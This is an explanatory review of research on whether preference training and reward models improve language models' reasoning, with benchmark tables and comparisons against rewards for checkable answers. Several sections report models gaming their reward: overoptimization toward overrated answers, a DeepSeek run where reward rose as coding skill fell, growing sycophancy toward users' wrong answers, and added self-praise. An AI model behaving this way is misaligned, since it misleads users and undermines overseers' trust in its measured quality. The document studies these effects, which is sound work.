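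The averages don't show the weaknesses in the areas that matter most for reasoning. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picked the on-topic answer 98 per cent of the time and the right answer to safety questions 97 per cent of the time, but the factually accurate answer 85 per cent of the time and the correct mathematical one 78 per cent. On JudgeBench's reasoning questions it scored 75.5 per cent, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, scored 89.8 per cent at its highest effort setting. On knowledge questions the Skywork model scored higher than o3-mini, with 76.6 per cent against 67.5.

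High scores on RM-Bench may also overstate how well a reward model separates substance from style elsewhere. Its mathematics and programming problems come from public test sets, and Malik and colleagues wrote new prompts for their benchmark partly to avoid such reuse. When Cao and colleagues fitted their 87 weights to some of the RM-Bench labels, several judges agreed almost perfectly with the remaining labels. Cao and colleagues attribute this to clear style differences in those pairs, which make the right choice easy to predict.

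### Length and the biases that remain

Length is the feature researchers have studied most. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers win more often than shorter ones in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined how this affects training in *A Long Way to Go*. According to a summary by Zamaraeva and colleagues, they found that answers grow longer and that length accounts for much of the measured gain from preference training.

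Accuracy may still have risen despite that finding. In the worked example, accuracy rose from 30 to 54 per cent even though polish accounted for four fifths of the gain in reward.

The direction of length bias depends on the data. Cao and colleagues found that wordier answers tended to win in the preference dataset Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K. Newer reward models often favor shorter answers too strongly, as four of the five in *One Bias After Another* did. The paper attributes this to training data that developers had selected to remove a preference for length.

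They then tried to remove the bias from trained reward models. They averaged each model's internal activations over long versions of correct solutions, then over short versions of the same solutions. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents length, and they subtracted it from the model's activations before the model computed a score. In the oldest of the five models, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

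The correction barely improved accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the reward model scored 64 sampled solutions to each problem and the highest-scoring one was kept, a method known as best-of-N. Removing the length direction cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of correct solutions rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Length already had little influence on which of these solutions was chosen, so removing its effect could change little. The gain could be larger for a policy whose answers have grown longer over extended training.

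The same kind of correction reduced two other biases, a preference for answers in certain positions in a list and a preference for confident wording. It failed on a third, agreement with the user. The researchers chose questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right.

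Reward models' scores also correlated with how closely the text resembled the style of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4, and the researchers expect them to be hard to remove with simple corrections too.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers correct for length, training may push the policy towards flattery or confident wording instead. This would not happen in the worked example, because the two features are independent and setting $b$ to zero leaves the odds of a correct answer unchanged. The argument applies to features that tend to occur together in real answers and that each carry some information about quality.

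### Pushing a reward model too far

In the worked example, lowering $\beta$ always raises accuracy if $a$ is above zero. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 would make 76 per cent of answers correct and 96 per cent polished. Real training can go wrong when $\beta$ is lowered, because the policy may find rare kinds of answer that the reward model badly overrates.

In a hypothetical example, a reward model scores correct answers 1, ordinary wrong answers 0, and an odd kind of wrong answer 3. The starting model is correct 30 per cent of the time and gives the odd kind of wrong answer one time in a thousand. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

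| $\beta$ | Correct answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 53% | 0.57 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1.03 |
| 1/3 | 41% | 2.05 |
| 1/4 | 9% | 2.81 |

As $\beta$ decreases, the policy at first shifts mostly from ordinary wrong answers to correct ones. The odd answers are initially too rare to matter, but their probability grows by a factor of $e^{3/\beta}$, while that of correct answers grows by only $e^{1/\beta}$, so the odd answers eventually make up most of the output. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this change.

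Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels for every answer would have cost too much, they let a large reward model play the part of the human. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimised against the smaller ones, and tracked the large one's score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves described the gain in that score:

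$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(u - v\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(u - v \log d)$$

The coefficients $u$ and $v$ are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = u/2v$ and falls back to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{u/v - 1}$. The experiment measures "true quality" by a reward model's score, so the curves do not directly show how many answers were correct.

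Best-of-N moves a policy only a short way along its curve. The divergence is about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so going from 16 samples to 64 raises $d$, the square root of that, from about 1.4 to 1.8. This may be why Liu, Zeng and colleagues saw almost no decline with their newer reward models. On five sets of questions with known answers, accuracy kept improving as they sampled more answers, except with their 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

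Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, and DeepSeek-AI kept its training against reward models short to avoid reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Zamaraeva and colleagues, showed that if every possible policy is allowed, no imperfect reward is safe to raise without limit, except in trivial cases. This theoretical result is about what could happen, and is little help in predicting how soon a fall begins in practice.

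Benchmark scores do not predict well how much correctness a reward model passes on, either. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues tested a newer benchmark of their own. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 answers. They also used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with reinforcement learning. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 gave similar results.

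Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped the policy. They were built on a different language model from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a strong reward model's recipe to their own policy's language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

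## Do models score higher on reasoning tests after preference training?

The most direct way to find out is to give a model the same test before and after preference training and grade both sets of answers against an answer key rather than by a rater's judgment.

### OpenAI's early comparisons

InstructGPT, an early model that Ouyang and colleagues trained with RLHF, scored below GPT-3 on several public language benchmarks. These included SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, and a French-to-English translation test. DROP is the most relevant to reasoning because many of its questions require counting or arithmetic.

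To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. They added this term to the quantity that the policy maximises:

$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The term rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this reward. Adding the term made the drops in test scores smaller and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below GPT-3's. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than adding this term.

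The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the version trained with RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. Both averaged about 74 per cent. OpenAI took this to mean that the later training had not much changed what the model could do. The training did change how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

An unchanged average on multiple-choice exams is weak evidence about whether a model's worked reasoning has improved. The score records only which option the model picked, so a model that starts to set out valid steps gains nothing on questions it could already answer by recognition. Many exam questions also test recall, and in an average over many exams, a gain in one subject can offset a loss in another. Later comparisons show that multiple-choice scores and scores on worked problems can change by different amounts. In one, a model's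 score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, rose by about one point after preference training, while its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly doubled.

### The same models on different preference data

The meaning of a higher reasoning score depends on how the preferred answer in each training pair was chosen. When people choose, they reward correctness only as far as they notice it. When an AI judge chooses, the model may be learning from what the judge knows. A program can also choose by comparing each final answer with an answer key. Those pairs carry the same kind of information as the automatic check in RLVR, even when developers train on them with DPO, so a gain from them isn't evidence that human preferences improve reasoning.

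The MMLU and MATH figures come from *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the same two models with DPO on several public datasets and kept the training settings constant. Both models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. People rated the answers in HelpSteer, GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated those in TuluDPO. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. All figures are percentages.

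| Model and test | Before | HelpSteer (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | TuluDPO (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 12.1 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH | 38.6 | 38.2 | 39.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 62.3 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 71.9 | 74.9 | 76.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 36.2 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 43.1 |
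| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBH | 47.9 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 72.4 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 73.1 |

Preference training raised the mathematics scores in every case, and HelpSteer, the human-rated dataset, raised them least. But HelpSteer is small, a language model graded 35 per cent of its prompts as average or worse, and the datasets also differ in their questions and in who wrote the answers, so the result does not show that people are worse judges than GPT-4. The choice of questions clearly matters, since the ORPO dataset had the largest share of mathematics (29 per cent) and produced the highest GSM8K scores for both models.

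The labels were also noisy. Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with a separate reward model, and its scores matched the labels only 70 to 80 per cent of the time in the four general-purpose datasets.

### Pairs labeled by correctness

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used an answer key to label solutions as right or wrong. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempt each of 2,000 GSM8K problems up to five times to get both a right and a wrong solution, then trained the same model with DPO to prefer the right ones. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 83.1 to 86.6 per cent. But they tested it on only 350 problems, so the gain is 12 problems and could easily be chance.

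They also asked the model to check each of its answers and mark it pass or fail. Before training, it rejected 68 per cent of its wrong answers (40 of 59). After training, it rejected 45 per cent (21 of 47). This drop is harder to attribute to chance than the gain in accuracy. The model also rejected fewer of its correct answers (10.2 per cent, down from 13.4), so it had become more likely to approve its answers, whether or not they were right.

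Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training itself makes a model more confident in its output. The errors that survived training may have been harder to spot, but that does not easily explain what happened when they trained another copy of the model on pairs of verdicts instead of pairs of solutions. This copy made about as many errors as the original, with an accuracy of 83.6 per cent, and still marked only 46 per cent of its errors as wrong.

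Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the labels in a more controlled way in *Decomposing the Delta*. They had a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model write all the solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on those solutions. In one dataset, the preferred solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect. In the others, both were correct, both were incorrect, or the incorrect solution was preferred to the correct one.

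In Lee and colleagues' study, the model averaged about 71.1 per cent on mathematics tests before preference training and between 71.9 and 73.0 per cent afterwards, depending on the dataset. Training the model to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones worked best, but even training it to prefer the incorrect ones gave a small gain. The researchers conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning, not from whether the final answer is right.

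The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Solutions with wrong answers probably don't contain better reasoning, on average, than solutions with right ones, so better reasoning in the preferred solutions is an unlikely explanation for the gain from reversed pairs. Training on any of these pairs might have changed the length or form of the model's answers in a way that helped. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which can make random variation look like a gain of about a point.

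### Labels from the size of the model

Developers can also label preferences without people, judges or answer keys. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two models of different sizes answer every prompt and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. They argue that the model being trained can learn from the difference between the two answers (the delta), even when it could already write better answers than either.

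In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to make it prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Imitation moved the model towards the examples, whereas DPO greatly exaggerated the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. That difference was purely one of presentation, but if the preferred answers are more often correct, DPO could improve reasoning in the same way.

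They then applied the method to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the test scores of the model that wrote the preferred answers and of the policy after training on those answers. The last row shows results from training on the original Tülu 3 data, which used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge. The starting MATH score is much higher than the one Djuhera and colleagues report for a similar model because the test set-ups differed, so scores are comparable only within a study.

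| Preference data | GSM8K, preferred writer | GSM8K, policy | MATH, preferred writer | MATH, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 76.0 | – | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| Tülu 3 data, GPT-4o as judge | – | 84.2 | – | 42.6 |

The GSM8K results in the second row support the hypothesis well. Both Qwen models were much worse at these problems than the policy (the smaller one scored 39.2 per cent), yet the policy improved by almost four points. The MATH results are weaker support, because every model that wrote the preferred solutions was better at MATH than the policy was at the start, so the policy could have improved just by learning from better solutions.

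Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models. Its labels matched the size-based ones for 80.5 per cent of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a MATH score of 40.6 per cent, compared with 42.6 for the size-based labels, and the averages over 11 benchmarks were almost equal (62.9 and 63.4 respectively). For these pairs, using a strong AI judge added little beyond labelling by model size.

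To explain why weak answers can help, they prove a result for a much simpler learner that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the policy, the preferred teacher and the rejected teacher. Training can improve the policy if

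$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal. On the right, $e_0$ is the part of the policy's direction that has nothing to do with the truth, $e_\Delta$ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers, and the term in brackets is their overlap, or how closely they line up. For example, a policy with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ classifies about 80 per cent of points correctly, and teachers with cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 classify about 70 and 63 per cent correctly. The left side is then $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so training can help as long as the overlap is below 0.09. Unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so their overlap is close to zero.

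Real models may break that last assumption, because two models can differ consistently in style as well as in accuracy. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a single feature gives away. If the preferred model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label correctly with probability

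$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If one model uses bullet points in 90 per cent of its answers and the other in 30 per cent, guessing which model wrote an answer from bullet points alone is right 80 per cent of the time. More data from the same two models does not weaken this shortcut. The researchers found that in pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, the preferred answer was longer 82 per cent of the time. For GSM8K answers from another pair of models, formatting alone separated preferred from rejected answers perfectly.

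They then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model that scored 51.9 per cent on GSM8K before this training. Pairs drawn from many models and ranked by an AI judge raised its score by 6.3 points. Pairs from two models raised it by an average of 0.5 points across several choices of the two models. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the judged pairs raised the score by 0.6 points and the two-model pairs lowered it by 1.1 points.

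This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' test on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger model of the same family, where size-based pairs raised GSM8K scores from 73.5 to 80.6 per cent, not far behind the 83.1 per cent from judged data. The studies used different models to write the answers and mostly different policies, so it is unclear which difference matters. Curci and colleagues' explanation is also unproven, because they did not remove the stylistic shortcuts and retrain. When they drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, average scores improved for three of four policies. This fits their explanation, but the gains remained well below those from judged data.

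Lee and colleagues widened the gap between the two writers by using increasingly capable models to write the preferred answers, while a 3-billion-parameter model wrote all the rejected ones. Scores in science and programming rose as the gap widened, but scores in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, barely moved. The researchers suggest that the model they trained was already too good at mathematics to gain much. The preferred answers also got better as the gap widened, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a wider gap from the effect of better answers.

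Geng and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the preferred answers' quality from the effect of the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers. They trained the policy on answers from each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap grew to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the policy's own, better ones added little. Two pairings lowered the policy's average score. In both, the 72B model wrote the preferred answers and another strong model, 32B or 14B, wrote the rejected ones, so training may have taught the policy to avoid good answers.

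Developers have since used the method on a larger scale. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, presents preference training as a way to increase capability beyond what imitation can achieve. When the developers trained the Olmo 3 reasoning model further to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, it got worse. They instead used DPO to train it to prefer Qwen3 32B's reasoning to that of a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B.

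The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) found that DPO on the same data at first lowered another open model's accuracy on benchmarks. Its developers had seen no such drop in a conventional model. Instella-MoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread the work evenly among those parts, DPO improved helpfulness and left reasoning intact.

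Training on size-based pairs can also have the unintended effect of making a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B Olmo 3 model sided with users in a sycophancy test more than twice as often after DPO as before. Training on the size-based pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

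### Thinking before a chat answer

The studies discussed so far used fixed pairs of answers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models on answers the models generated during training, using a preference reward model. Each model wrote a long chain of thought before its answer, and the reward model scored only the answer, without access to the chain of thought. For comparison, the researchers trained a matching version of each model that answered directly. They did 40 training runs in all, starting from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with about 7,500 prompts taken mostly from real conversations.

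Models that thought before answering scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat benchmarks than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and 1 to 3 points higher on creative writing and general knowledge. Language models judged the chat answers, but in a small blind test over 50 prompts, people also preferred the thinking version of one model to the direct version 62 per cent of the time.

The MATH-500 results look different. This table shows the runs that used GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that worked best. "Original" is the score of Meta's or Alibaba's finished chat model, before the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate example answers in their format.

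| Starting model | Answers | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | directly | – | 13.0 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | after thinking | – | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | directly | – | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | after thinking | – | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | directly | 45.2 | 28.8 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | after thinking | 45.2 | 40.6 | 45.2 |
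| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | directly | 74.6 | 54.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | after thinking | 74.6 | 62.6 | 65.0 |

Reinforcement learning with a preference reward raised the mathematics score in all eight runs. Bhaskar and colleagues contrast this with earlier preference training that had lowered the score. For the two Instruct models, much of the gain only made up for what they had lost through imitation. The Qwen model stayed below its original score, and the thinking version of the Llama model only returned to its original score. Thinking first also gave no consistent advantage, since the thinking version was ahead after reinforcement learning for only one of the four starting models.

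Results on the knowledge tests were mixed. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, scores rose in seven of the eight runs, but after training the thinking version scored lower than the direct one for three of the four starting models. On PopQA, which asks for facts about both famous and obscure subjects, the thinking version scored higher for three of the four. Scores on a set of logic puzzles fell in six of the eight runs.

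When the researchers switched to a newer, better Skywork reward model, the thinking Llama's average chat score rose from 35.4 to 39.0, but its MMLU-Redux score fell from 61.7 to 47.7 per cent. Its PopQA score rose slightly, so the drop may have come more from trouble with the multiple-choice format than from lost knowledge.

The answers also changed in ways unrelated to accuracy. In the runs from the Llama base model, both versions wrote about 170 more words per answer than before. The share of answers containing self-praise, such as announcing a comprehensive response, rose by 11 percentage points in the direct version and 22 in the thinking version. When the researchers had the reward model score the chain of thought together with the answer, average performance fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They concluded that the reward model was poorly suited to judging reasoning.

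### Human judgement or correctness information

None of these studies compared human labels with other labels on the same answers, so we can't say exactly how much human judgement contributes. The limited evidence suggests a small effect. Training on HelpSteer, the only dataset here with human ratings, raised GSM8K scores by less than a point and MATH scores by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Bhaskar and colleagues got larger gains with a reward model they describe as trained on human preferences, but language models wrote and ranked much of its training data.

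Information about correctness probably accounts for more of the gains, and preference pairs can contain it even if nobody checks the answers against a key. Qwen 2.5 3B solves 63.1 per cent of MATH problems and the 1.5B model solves 41.6 per cent. If their successes were independent, only the larger model would be right on 37 per cent of problems and only the smaller one on 15 per cent. A label that always prefers the larger model's answer would therefore pick the right one 71 per cent of the time when exactly one is right. The true figure is probably higher, because both models tend to solve the same easy problems. An AI judge that can solve some of the problems also adds information about correctness.

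Correct labels cannot explain all of the improvement, though, because Lee and colleagues still found a gain when they trained on reversed pairs. The rest could come from better-organised working, or just from a change in the form of the answers. Repeating that experiment several times for each dataset, with a fixed stopping point and answers matched for length and format, would help distinguish between these explanations.

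## How does it compare with rewards for checkable answers in mathematics and code?

Many developers now use both kinds of reward on the same model. Testing the model after each stage of training gives a first idea of what each reward contributes, although the stages also differ in many other ways.

### Two training pipelines, stage by stage

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. The table gives scores after each stage for three model sizes. HumanEval is a set of Python problems, and a problem counts as solved here if at least one of ten attempts passes its tests. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, with a correction for length.

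| Size and test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 70B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| 70B, MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B, HumanEval | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| 70B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 405B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
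| 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| 405B, HumanEval | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| 405B, AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO raised the chat score by 19 to 23 points at every model size, and RLVR added less than two points. In mathematics, the effects of the two stages depended on model size. For the 8B model, DPO accounted for 10.5 of the 12.2 points gained on MATH. For the 405B model, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. Neither stage changed the HumanEval scores much, and the RLVR problems included no programming.

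Preference training has two advantages in these figures. Language models wrote and ranked most of the DPO pairs, and about 8 per cent of the prompts in the pool for that stage were mathematics problems, so the pairs could contain a good deal of information about correctness. RLVR also came after DPO, which might already have produced the easier gains. We can't tell from the table how much RLVR would have added straight after fine-tuning.

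DeepSeek-AI relied much more on automatic checks. *DeepSeek-R1*, which also appeared in *Nature*, gives scores for each stage in a later edition. According to Lambert's book on RLHF, Alibaba used the same recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, and Xiaomi used it for MiMo 7B.

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with automatic checks alone. To make R1, it went back to the base model and trained it to imitate a few thousand solutions in a readable, conversational style (Dev1). It then applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks and a reward for staying in one language (Dev2). DeepSeek-AI used that model to generate new solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of them and 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks (Dev3). The final stage combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

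| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Automatic checks | 77.9 | 95.9 | 1444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Imitation, readable solutions | 59.0 | 94.2 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Automatic checks | 74.0 | 95.9 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Imitation, 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
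| R1 | Automatic checks and reward models | 79.8 | 97.3 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The effect of RLVR is clearest in the step from Dev1 to Dev2, which raised the AIME score by 15 points and the rating on Codeforces, a programming competition site, by 153. The AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7 points, while the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark with an AI judge, fell by 3.8. A higher chat score doesn't always come with better reasoning. For example, Dev1's AlpacaEval score was twice R1-Zero's, but it solved far fewer of the AIME problems. DeepSeek-AI attributes the lower AIME score to the small number of examples Dev1 had imitated.

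The final stage raised the two chat scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points. DeepSeek-AI describes the gains in mathematics and code as marginal. That is fair for mathematics, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage. We can't tell how much each kind of reward contributed to these gains, because the reward models were used only towards the end of the stage, while the automatic checks ran throughout.

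The Arena-Hard gain also comes partly from training the policy to score well with a judge much like the one that later graded it. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare 66,000 pairs of answers, with judging instructions in Arena-Hard's own format. However, DeepSeek-AI did instruct the judge to work out its own answer first and to correct mistakes, and it kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length.

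Training against this reward model could damage reasoning. DeepSeek-AI gives an example of reward hacking from a training run in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces fell. The reward model was trained only on prompts that did not call for reasoning, and it scored the final summary but not the reasoning before it.

### One training method, different rewards

Yin and colleagues removed most of the differences that make such pipelines hard to interpret. They trained the same base model several times with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind much of RLHF, and changed only the prompts and the reward between runs. Each run made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts.

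The prompts came from three sources: competition problems from MATH, web questions with known answers in many subjects, and chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4 per cent of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics. A rule compared the final answer with the answer key for the MATH problems, and a small language model did so for the web questions. The alternative to these checks was a preference reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored whole answers without access to any key.

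The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The AIME column averages the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams, with 32 attempts at each problem. MBPP is another set of Python problems.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
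| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat requests with a preference reward improved mathematical performance almost as much as RLVR on mathematics problems. The chat-trained model solved three fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems than the RLVR model and one fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems. It also scored 2.6 points lower on AIME, though some of that gap may be due to chance. Yin and colleagues repeated only one run, a different one, with a new random seed, and its AIME score changed by 1.5 points.

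The two runs on mathematics prompts are the most directly comparable because they used the same problems in the same order. The run with the answer check scored 1.0 point higher on MATH-500, 1.8 higher on AIME and 2.5 higher on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. On MBPP, the runs with the reward model finished several points behind those with a check. This may not be a lasting weakness, since the chat-trained model had scored 61.1 after ten passes through its prompts, and a run with a smaller reward model finished at 61.4.

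The chat scores differ far more. Models trained with an answer check scored 35 per cent or below on AlpacaEval, whatever prompts were used. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same base model on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3 per cent. Models trained with the reward model scored higher as the prompts became more open-ended.

Length and formatting explain little of this gap. The chat-trained model wrote longer answers on AlpacaEval (a median of 729 tokens, against 434 to 440 for the models trained on checkable answers), but on Arena-Hard it still scored 77.0 after a correction for length and formatting, compared with 62.8 for RLVR on mathematics. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval gap between these two models shrank from 31 points to 13. All the judges were language models,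 and the correction does not cover tone or stated confidence. The judges may therefore have preferred the chat-trained model's answers for their accuracy, relevance or more persuasive manner.

Yin and colleagues repeated some of the runs with a larger Qwen model and, in an appendix, with a small Llama model.

| Starting model | Training | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
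| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 68.4 | 8.5 | 32.9 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics, answer check | 82.4 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Chat, reward model | 81.0 | 15.7 | 90.2 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 43.6 | 2.8 | 54.9 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics, answer check | 46.8 | 3.5 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 35.1 |

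The 8B model did better on AIME after chat training than after RLVR, but the 4B model did worse, so neither reward is reliably better on hard problems in runs of this length. The Llama model gained much less from both. Its HumanEval score rose by 1.8 points, or three problems, while the Qwen models gained between 24 and 57 points. Meta had already trained the Llama model to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen models were base models, so much of what the Qwen models learned may have been how to behave in a test.

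### Did the models reason better?

Yin and colleagues had a language model separate reasoning errors from format errors on MATH-500. The base model made reasoning errors on 26.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 19.6 per cent after RLVR on mathematics and 20.0 per cent after chat training. Format errors stayed below 1 per cent in both cases. Yin and colleagues conclude that training improved the models' reasoning, not just the format of their answers.

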